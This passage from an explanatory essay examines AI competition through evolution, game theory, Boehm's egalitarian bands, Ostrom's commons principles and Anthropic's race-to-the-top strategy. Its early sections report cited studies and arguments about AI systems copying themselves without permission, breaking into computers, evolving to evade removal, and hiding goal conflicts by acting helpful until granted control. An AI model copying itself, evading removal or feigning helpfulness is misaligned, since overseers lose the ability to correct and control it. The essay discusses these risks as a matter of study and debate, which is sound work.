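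Boudry and Friederich answer with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, two competitive industries that grew safer. Airlines want passengers to trust them, and a security failure can ruin them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Regulation also helped in both industries.

These cases show that competition need not reduce safety, but they depend on customers being able to see the harm and on the responsible firm paying for it. AI may not meet either condition. Customers also don't always choose the product that is safest for everyone. Rönn cites a 2016 study in which most people approved of self-driving cars that would protect pedestrians even if this harmed the passengers, but were much less willing to buy one. Boudry and Friederich themselves add that regulators can list the ways a reactor might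 fail far more easily than the ways a general-purpose AI might.

The domestication reply also doesn't answer most of the argument about companies. Even if every AI system were tame, the fastest developers could still take over the market. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a version of the reply for general readers, accepts that developers racing to build a powerful technology may be tempted to release dangerous and untested products.

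### What would make AI evolution wild

Both sides agree that AI would become dangerous if it went feral, meaning it copied itself without human permission. Natural selection would then take over only if the copies varied, passed on their differences and competed for something scarce, such as computing time or money, and if people failed to remove all of them.

The last condition matters because failed attempts at removal would select for copies that are hard to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a thousand is evasive at first, and each clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of evasive ones. If the survivors of both kinds multiply equally fast between clean-ups, evasive copies make up 1% of the population after one clean-up, 9% after two and half after three.

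This comparison comes from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who warned in April 2026 that AI capable of such evolution may soon appear. They also dispute the analogy with dogs and cattle, because breeding cows for milk does not help them escape, while breeding AI for intelligence might. They conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be absolute, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

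Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that chess programs have grown vastly better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent that writes software and uses the internet has many more ways to act on a plan. The chess record is therefore weak evidence about how hard such an agent would be to control. Boudry's argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is stronger. Müller and colleagues think that so many people selecting models for so many purposes resembles an ecosystem. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and nobody would say those crops had gone wild.

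The dispute then turned to how near the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. They also argue that developers can test only how a system behaves, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also worked for millennia by looking only at the animal. This does little to answer the point about rare failures, because one bad dog cannot do much damage. But he is right that copying alone is not evolution. A system that copies itself once in a test has shown one of the necessary abilities, but a wild population would need to keep reproducing for many generations. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

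In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system can evolve, and to assess the software around a model as well as the model itself. Without such thresholds, regulators would struggle to tell when domestication had ended.

Wild selection might not make AI wholly selfish either. In the formal model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection can favour AI systems that combine helping humans with serving themselves, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either behaviour alone. This can happen even if the AI systems do not care about people. But if they cannot target their help accurately enough, selection favours systems that do not help at all.

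### Does an AI need a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, argued on Twitter in 2023 that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He wrote that humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, as baboons and wolves did, and that orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He expected engineers to design AI to be like politicians' staff, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want the boss's job.

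The writer Karl von Wendt replied that a conflict of goals is enough, even without a love of power. If two agents want incompatible things, each has a reason to get the other out of the way, and the more capable one will probably succeed. A company building a dam, for example, may flood a village without having anything against the people who live there. Von Wendt added that a capable AI might hide such a conflict by behaving helpfully until people had given it enough control, and that dictators often begin as trusted subordinates.

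LeCun and von Wendt are partly talking about different things. LeCun is probably right that intelligence does not by itself create a desire for rank, but von Wendt is right that an agent can seek control without that desire. They still disagree about whether AI systems will persistently pursue goals that conflict with ours. LeCun assumes that engineers will prevent this, and von Wendt objects that nobody knows how. Boudry sides with LeCun, arguing that a program's goals are narrow and last only as long as its task. That argument becomes weaker as developers give AI agents longer tasks and more freedom in how to carry them out.

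## The argument that human cooperation can hold dominance in check

A person can dominate others only if they put up with it, and they often refuse. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that people in small foraging bands want rank as much as anyone does but also hate being bossed about, so they join forces against anybody who tries it. He calls this reverse dominance, because the followers end up dominating the would-be leader. If Boehm is right, humans evolved both to seek dominance and to restrain those who seek it, and anyone who predicts from human nature that AI developers will race is ignoring the second tendency.

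### How a band restrains a bully

In the 1960s the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, a band of fewer than three dozen Inuit in northern Canada. A forceful man named Inuttiaq led the church services and tried to make the congregation stand at certain points. People obeyed at first, but more and more of them ignored him, and he gave up. Standing in church takes almost no effort, but Boehm thinks the Utku worried about where his boldness might lead.

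Boehm's 1993 survey of 48 societies and the longer one in his book describe many ways that groups restrain members who try to dominate. Gossip is the mildest. Members of a band keep track of one another's conduct, and everyone knows it. If gossip is not enough, they criticise or mock the person. The !Kung of the Kalahari may call a man who acts superior "Big Chief", and when a would-be chief among the Hadza tried to get others to work for him, they let him see that they found it funny. The Arapaho let one leader keep his title but ignored his orders. Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his campaigns became almost suicidal.

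As a last resort, the band kills the offender. One of his own kinsmen often does it, with everyone's agreement, so that no relative wants revenge. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* excerpts Boehm's 1993 article, including the case of a Yaruro "chief" in South America who was killed for making his own deals with outsiders.

These sanctions work because a leader in a nomadic band has little to fight back with. He does not own the land or the water, and he usually cannot force anyone to stay. Boehm adds in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that spears let a weak man kill a strong one from a distance, and that language lets victims tell the rest of the band what a bully did when nobody else was looking. The band also needs to be nearly unanimous, because if it split in half over a man, the fight could do more harm than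 he had.

Boehm traces both the drive to dominate and the resistance to it back about seven million years. Humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all form hierarchies, dislike being dominated and form coalitions against those above them, so their common ancestor probably did too. On his account, the ability of a whole community to unite against a dominant member came later. In *Zoon politikon*, Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019) agree with Maner and Case that bands controlled their leaders in this way until about the end of the last ice age, and attribute the return of strong rulers to accumulated wealth.

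Boehm admits that he did not draw a careful sample for the survey. Information on the subject is scarce, so he used any source that had some. To guard against bias, he did look for small societies in which one person held great authority. Even so, his cases show only that people in many places restrain dominators, not how often people try and fail. The first person to speak up against a violent man risks being killed, and some groups certainly failed to restrain one. In Greenland, a physically powerful shaman killed repeatedly, and the frightened members of his group simply treated him with great respect.

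Executions may also have made humans tamer. The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks they removed the most violently hot-tempered men over many generations, but *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes him admitting that nobody can calculate how common they were or how strongly they shaped evolution. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* points out that a coalition able to kill its strongest member safely can also kill anyone else. Being known as a troublemaker, or even as a bringer of bad luck, would then have been dangerous, and evolution would have favoured conformity as well as fairness.

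Societies with rulers also execute people. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* examined ethnographic documents on 131 societies and found evidence of execution as a punishment in 34% of them. Executions were somewhat more likely to appear in the documents on societies with social classes, while egalitarian societies were much more likely to punish people through their reputations. The study covered offences such as adultery, rape and breaking religious rules, so the findings do not directly test Boehm's claims about bullies. They do suggest that egalitarian societies more typically punish people by damaging their reputations than by killing them.

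### Were our ancestors equal?

Boehm uses evidence from recent foragers as a guide to the distant past. Singh and Glowacki (2022) argue in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* that these foragers are a poor guide. Farmers and states long ago took over many of the richest places to live, such as the Nile valley, and changed the foragers who remained. The !Kung are a standard example of an egalitarian people, yet early reports describe hereditary leaders among them, who had considerable influence according to one report. The leaders' authority seems to have declined after Bantu herders moved in during the 1920s.

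Where wild food is plentiful and reliable, foragers often settle down and become unequal. Singh and Glowacki list 34 regions in which foragers settled at least part of the time, many of them with marked inequality. When the Spanish arrived in southern Florida in the 1500s, the Calusa lived mainly on fish and had a hereditary sovereign who collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages. Even if such places were rare, natural selection could have acted on many people living in them. If foragers occupied 500 equal patches of land, 499 as thinly as the !Kung and one as densely as the most crowded fishing peoples of New Guinea, about a quarter of all the people would live in the one crowded patch.

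There is little direct evidence of ancient hierarchy. Archaeologists have found lavish burials, including some of children, at sites such as Sungir in Russia, but most such sites are less than about 35,000 years old, and their meaning is disputed. For earlier periods, Singh and Glowacki mostly infer hierarchy from signs that people ate foods that could support it, such as heaps of shells from about 130,000 years ago on the coast of southern Africa. Rising seas have flooded many of the places where better evidence might be.

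If bands punished domineering people for a hundred thousand years, it is hard for Boehm to explain why so many people still want to dominate. Singh and Glowacki can explain it because, in their theory, some societies rewarded dominance. Boehm could reply that bands mostly punished conduct, so an ambitious man who backed down in time suffered little for his ambition. Inuttiaq, for example, stopped giving orders and kept his neighbours' respect. In *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, David Wengrow and David Graeber propose a third possibility, that Ice Age foragers deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality, often with the seasons.

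The argument about AI can hold whichever of these histories is right, because it depends on people being able to restrain dominators, as Boehm's cases show they can, and not on their having done so everywhere for most of the past. But we can't assume that restraint is our natural state and will return by itself. People restrain dominators in some conditions and submit in others, so we need to know which conditions AI developers are in.

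Singh and Glowacki discuss an important check on dominance. A man who controls a rich fishing site can exploit those who depend on him only until they would do better to leave or fight. If equally good sites exist elsewhere, they'll put up with much less. Game theorists, experimental economists and researchers who study shared resources have found several other checks.

### Meeting again

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets T = 5 if it races while its rival holds back, R = 3 if both hold back and P = 1 if both race. Suppose two developers play this game repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round.

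Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks the game may soon end. Permanent restraint is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

Racing now brings T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

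δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a developer gains by cheating once, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the rival retaliates. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and cheating 9. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the developer cheats.

Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to race, both race, however much they care about the future. Cooperation also breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. Neither side can retaliate after that round, so both race in it. Cooperating in the round before cannot change that, so both race then too, and so on back to the first round.

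Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another for 200 rounds with these same payoffs. Fourteen entered. The simplest program, tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did last. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from people who knew what had won before. Tit for tat won again.

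Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it is never the first to defect. It won by scoring well against nearly every program, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. The top eight entries in the first tournament also never defected first. But a program's success depended on which other programs had entered, and Axelrod found that a more forgiving program would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it.

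Forgiveness matters more when players can misread each other. Suppose two companies both play tit for tat, and one mistakes its rival's routine experiment for a secret attempt to get ahead. It retaliates, and the two then keep taking turns punishing each other. Sometimes letting an offence pass works better in these conditions, although a rival who knows about this policy can take advantage of it.

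A bigger difficulty is that tit for tat is designed for two players. If five companies have agreed to hold back and one starts racing, the other four can retaliate by racing too. But this hurts the companies that kept their word as much as the one that broke it, so larger groups need ways to punish only the offender.

### Reputation

One way to sustain cooperation is to remember who behaved badly and treat them accordingly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews mathematical models in which a few agents who favour partners with a good reputation can set off cooperation across a large population. It also describes models and experiments in which a small number of players who always cooperate can keep others cooperating. In the models, this effect depends partly on how strongly the population favours whoever is most successful.

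An AI company that held back regardless of what its rivals did might steady them in the same way, but only if it stayed close enough to the front of the race for them to care. A company's reputation also depends on what others can see. In a band of forty people, somebody will notice if a hunter keeps the best meat for himself, but an AI company can gain a good reputation from the safety tests it publishes while doing something quite different with its unreleased models.

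### Paying to punish

People will also give up money to punish someone who has treated them badly. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of $10 to a stranger, who can accept it or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A purely selfish person would accept even a single dollar. Gintis and colleagues report that in experiments in more than 30 countries, the most common offer was half, and people often rejected offers of less than a quarter. The results vary by culture. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, almost three-quarters of offers were a quarter or less, but people refused only one of 70.

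The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether this willingness could sustain cooperation in a group. Their experiment, published in 2002, had 240 students play in groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money and could keep them or put some into a common project. Every unit put into the project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 in total but the giver lost 0.6. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32. If one gave nothing while the others gave everything, the free rider got 44 and the others got 24.

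In half of the rounds, students could also punish one another after seeing what each member had given. Every unit a student spent on punishment took 3 away from the person punished. If the three contributors in the example spent five units between them, the free rider would drop from 44 to 29, which is less than the 32 he would have had by contributing.

Students contributed much more when they could punish each other. In the last round without punishment, about three-quarters of them gave 5 units or less, while in the last round with it, more than three-quarters gave at least 15. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that no two students met twice, which meant that a punisher could not gain from the target's better behaviour later. Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once, and about three-quarters of the punishments went from an above-average contributor to a below-average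 one.

Punishing a free rider is itself a kind of public service, since one person gives something up and the whole group benefits. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* makes a similar point about Boehm's bands, where the power to keep dominators in check is a public good. Everyone would prefer that someone else take the risk of providing it. Bands partly solve this problem by acting together, whereas Fehr and Gächter's students seem to have punished because they were angry.

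People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a version of the experiment in 16 cities, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, students mostly punished free riders. In Athens and Muscat, among others, they also often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some of this was probably free riders taking revenge on those they suspected of having punished them. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 units in Boston to less than 6 in Athens. People punished cooperators more often where the rule of law was weak and things like tax evasion and fare-dodging were more widely tolerated.

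Students dividing small sums differ greatly from companies spending billions, but the result should worry anyone who hopes that AI companies will police one another in public. A company that slows down and urges its rivals to do the same makes them look reckless, and they may attack it for hypocrisy or self-interest instead of joining it. If no one whom both sides respect can rule on who is behaving badly, each side can see its own attacks as justified.

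### Rules that last

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had solved this problem in practice. They had made their own rules for using pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries, and some had kept those rules going for centuries.

One of her cases is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers used small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best places to set their nets. Members of the local cooperative spent roughly a decade working out a solution. Under their system, the fishers met each September to list the fishing sites, spaced so that no net would block the next, and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so that everyone got a turn at the best places as the fish migrated.

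The system needed little policing. If a fisher took a good site out of turn, the fisher assigned to it that day would find him there, and the others would back the assigned fisher because they wanted the same protection on their own days. The fishers settled most disputes in the coffeehouse. But Ostrom classed the system as fragile, partly because it set no clear limit on who could fish.

She studied successes and failures like these and identified eight principles that the durable arrangements tended to share. Frontier AI companies satisfy few of these principles.

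| Ostrom's principle | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Cost keeps most newcomers out, but the companies have no agreed limit on entry |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | An equal delay would preserve the leader's advantage, so those behind may object |
| Users can help change the rules | Companies can negotiate, but most of the people at risk are not in the room |
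| Monitors who answer to the users | Embedded evaluators could do this if every company admitted them |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Rivals have little to use between public criticism and racing themselves |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No court or panel has authority over both American and Chinese developers |
| Governments let users organise | Competition law may treat a joint slowdown as collusion |
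| Local rules fit inside larger ones | National laws can bind companies, but no authority stands above the states |

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. A government could exempt safety agreements from competition law with a single statute, but creating penalties that Washington and Beijing would both accept is much harder.

The comparison with a fishery also makes the AI companies' prospects look better than they are. Fishers who take too much usually see smaller catches before the stock collapses, and they can change their rules in response. AI developers may get no such warning, and the first serious failure could be irreversible.

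### Companies as members of a band

Some features of the industry do favour cooperation. A nomadic band usually has only half a dozen or so adult hunters, about the number of American companies at or near the front of the race. Members of a small group can monitor each other more easily than members of a group of hundreds. The companies also interact repeatedly, because each keeps releasing new models. Staff who move between companies have a good idea of how their former employers behave, so their movement partly serves the same purpose as gossip in a band.

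Secrecy makes cooperation harder to sustain. The condition δ ≥ 0.5 assumed that the other side notices cheating after one round. If it takes k rounds to notice, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. A developer whose secret training would go unnoticed for three rounds must value the next round at about 0.79 of the present one or more for cooperation to hold. Adding inspectors to an agreement might therefore be enough to make a company keep it. Anything that speeds up detection, such as embedded evaluators or protection for whistleblowers, makes cooperation easier even if the penalties stay the same.

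A prize that ends the contest undermines cooperation more. Take a developer with δ = 0.8, for which permanent restraint is worth 15 and ordinary cheating 9. Suppose that one round of racing alone also gives it a 10% chance of a lead so large that the contest ends and nobody can retaliate. If that victory is worth W, cheating is worth 5 + 0.1W + 0.9 × 4, or 8.6 + 0.1W. This is more than restraint is worth when W is above 64, a little over four times the value of cooperating forever. Someone who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will control both it and the future could easily value the prize more highly than that.

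Newcomers are a problem because they have no reputation to lose and have promised nothing. They can also catch up more easily if the established companies slow down. Ostrom's fishers in Alanya had the same problem, but with less at stake, because one new boat could not take all the fish.

Rival companies also have no equivalent of the hunters' spears, which let an ordinary member of a band threaten the strongest man at little risk. A company that wanted to stop a reckless competitor could criticise it, refuse to share safety research with it or lobby for laws against it, but the competitor might survive all three. Cutting off its supply of advanced chips would hurt it far more, but that power belongs to governments and chipmakers.

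### Employees as a modern coalition

The comparison with Boehm's bands is closer inside a company. A chief executive depends on a limited number of skilled researchers who can find well-paid work elsewhere, much as a leader among foragers depends on people who can leave for another camp. Employees can disobey by refusing an assignment or desert by resigning. They can also criticise their leaders in public, as those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did on behalf of the whole industry, although some of the leaders signed it too.

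This sort of pressure has restrained a company at least once. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested and some resigned, the company decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. But the programme continued with other contractors.

A band had less of this problem because the person it needed to restrain was one of its own members. A coalition inside one AI company can check its leader's desire for dominance but can't remove the incentive to race. Employees at all the leading companies, in China as well as the United States, would have to act together to remove it.

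The employees' interests differ from those of a bully's victims, too. Hunters who submitted to a bully lost food, wives and freedom, while AI researchers often own shares in their company and stand to become rich if it wins. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. They acted together, as Boehm would expect, but to return their leader to power. Most of the people who would suffer from a disaster are not employees, and they could not escape it by moving away, as hunters could leave a bully by joining another camp.

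Desertion also does less harm to a chief executive than it did to Geronimo. The company keeps its computers, money and models. The staff who resign are likely to be the more worried ones, so those who remain may be more willing to race. People who leave may even start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. This adds another company to the race, though it may be more careful than the old one.

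Employees could also lose this power. They have it because the company needs their work, and if AI takes over AI research, a chief executive will need far fewer people to agree with him. Gintis and colleagues think that weapons once made it easy for the many to control the strong, and that wealth later let the strong escape that control. A leader whose company could do research without researchers would have another way to escape it, so employees who want to use their power to refuse have reason to do so before then.

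## The argument that rivalry can be turned toward safety

Foraging bands stopped ambitious men from getting ahead. Some people in the AI industry would instead let companies keep competing and make safety one of the things they compete over. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a race to the top, and it was a large part of his case for founding the company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses the name to mean that a company can show that careful practices are possible, and that market pressure will then push its rivals to copy them. He denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

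### How safety could spread

Some of this copying needs no pressure, since any rival can use a method for making models safer if Anthropic publishes it. But Amodei emphasizes recruitment most. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

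This is a contest for prestige. The companies still want to come first, but their rank now depends partly on conduct that other people value.

The incentive can be strong even if no company keeps the reward for long. Suppose a safety practice costs a company 2, and a company that adopts it alone takes recruits and customers worth 3 from its rival. If both adopt it, neither gains recruits or customers from the other, but both pay the cost.

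| | B adopts the practice | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the practice** | −2, −2 | 1, −3 |
| **A does not** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both companies adopt the practice and end up worse off than if neither had, but here the public benefits from their failure to cooperate.

The result holds only if a company gives up less by adopting the practice than the 3 it can win or save. If adopting it also means losing a lead worth 10 over a rival, no company will adopt it for the sake of recruits.

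Recruits and customers must also be able to see which company follows the practice. If only half of them can tell, the reward falls to 1.5 and neither company adopts it. Worse, if a company can win the same people with a well-written document that costs 0.2, it will publish the document and skip the practice.

Rivalry can promote safety only if the people choosing between companies want it. Customers sometimes prefer looser safeguards. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. Recruits' stated reasons for choosing a company can also mislead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes Amodei's recruiting method but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic,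 which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

### The spread of safety frameworks

The best test so far began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

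Anthropic hoped that other companies would write similar policies. In its review, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months, and that some companies also added filters for bioweapons content like its own. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. These laws could matter most, because they also bind companies that do not care about being admired.

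It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused. The company was assessing its own influence, and its rivals faced the same public worries about AI, so they might have written such policies anyway. Amodei's story about recruits is also hard to check, because he refers to the practice involved only as "X".

More recently, Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment, as the theory predicts. Mowshowitz called both commitments excellent, but found that neither company was giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

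The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, reports mixed results across the wider industry. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment by running a broader set of tests and working with more outside testers. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all received failing grades. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safeguards.

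The same index also describes looser restrictions spreading among companies. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use of their models. Defence ministries are customers too, and they usually won't reward a company for refusing to work with them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy, which gave the public less assurance that it would ever stop. The new version separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets nonbinding public safety goals, and the company will grade its own progress on them. In return, Anthropic promised to show the public more of what it was doing by publishing a report on the risks of its models every three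 to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

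The company also cited competition as a reason in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

We would expect this from the table above. Anthropic says the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025 were manageable. It kept them, and some rivals built similar ones. A pause could have made it fall behind the leading developers, and it withdrew its promise to pause before reaching the levels where it expected the requirements to become unworkable.

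Another problem with promises is that a company gets credit as soon as it makes one but has to give something up only if it keeps it. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of its promise to pause could do little in 2026 except complain or leave.

The retreat may also have spread, because if companies copy a leader's caution, they can also copy its excuses for relaxing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

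Amodei defended the changes in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his defence in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as a need for flexibility. Amodei also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a real commercial cost, including a four-month delay in the general release of Anthropic's strongest models. The list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept such costs for safety, but it would be better evidence for a race to the top if it showed rivals accepting them too.

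### Two races at once

Amodei admits that even when the strategy works, the lead that gives a company more influence over others' safety practices also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races and drawing its rivals into both, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, because the best practices in the industry are still far from good enough.

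The bargain depends on how much Anthropic's lead speeds up the race, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose AI companies would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without Anthropic's example. If Anthropic leads, its example cuts the risk by a fifth, to 16%. If it follows close behind, its example cuts the risk by only a tenth, to 18%, so leading looks better. But if its lead also hurries everyone enough to raise the initial risk from 20% to 24%, cutting that by a fifth leaves 19.2%, and Anthropic would have done more good from second place. The two positions are equal when the lead raises the initial risk to 22.5%.

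Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei responds that Anthropic has tried to manage the tension, has made mistakes, and has a record that justifies the strategy overall. He also says that a company that is behind can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully. That is hard to reconcile with a comment Calvin attributes to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled that episode better.

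### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power. It gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They disagree on how fast AI should advance, and some run technology companies of their own, so the breadth of the coalition is better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of agreement on what should replace its strategy.

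Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, on the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He worries that prestige earned through caution can turn into dominance.

The center's first charge is that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. Anthropic's filing for the share sale said that each Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next". *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reported that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A week later Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on the process, and that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models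 entirely by itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not say where those limits should be set, but he proposed legal limits in his second essay on pacing, at the end of the month.

The second charge is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The third is that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* names California and New York as the states. Amodei had already given a different account of what Anthropic did in California in his reply to Calvin. He said the company supported the state's safety law when this was politically risky and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

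Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, is harder to defend. Wiblin explains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the government could have halted a model's training only by proving to a federal court that the risk was imminent, and that each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state laws only with a very strong national standard, and said the company would revise the wording. The episode shows a weakness in turning voluntary practices into law, because a company that helps write the law can also use it to limit the government's power over the company.

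Even so, a race to the top needs critics like these. If companies earn prestige by behaving carefully, somebody has to take it away when they stop. Wiblin thinks such pressure works surprisingly well, partly because companies are afraid of losing staff. Investors seem to have been less troubled. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement, though the statement came too late to be much of a test of investors' reaction.

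### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, wants safety-minded researchers to stop working for frontier companies. In his October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

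Bengio also rejected the belief, which he attributes to every American company, that it must build advanced AI first because only it would use the technology morally, since at most one company can be right about this. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described the same belief among his former colleagues. The belief is also hard to reconcile with the race to the top, because if that strategy succeeded, Anthropic's rivals would be nearly as careful as Anthropic, and it would have much less reason to fear losing to them.

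Amodei argues in his essays that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, which is a general answer to Bengio. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave a more personal answer a month before the letter, saying he works there because he hopes his research will make a disaster less likely.

If many researchers took Bengio's advice, Amodei's recruiting method would lose some of the people it relies on, who care about safety but are willing to join whichever frontier company is safest. Their refusal might still put more pressure on the companies than their choice of employer does, because to recruit them a company would have to be safe enough to change their minds, not just a little safer than its rivals.

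## The argument that AI firms should keep competing

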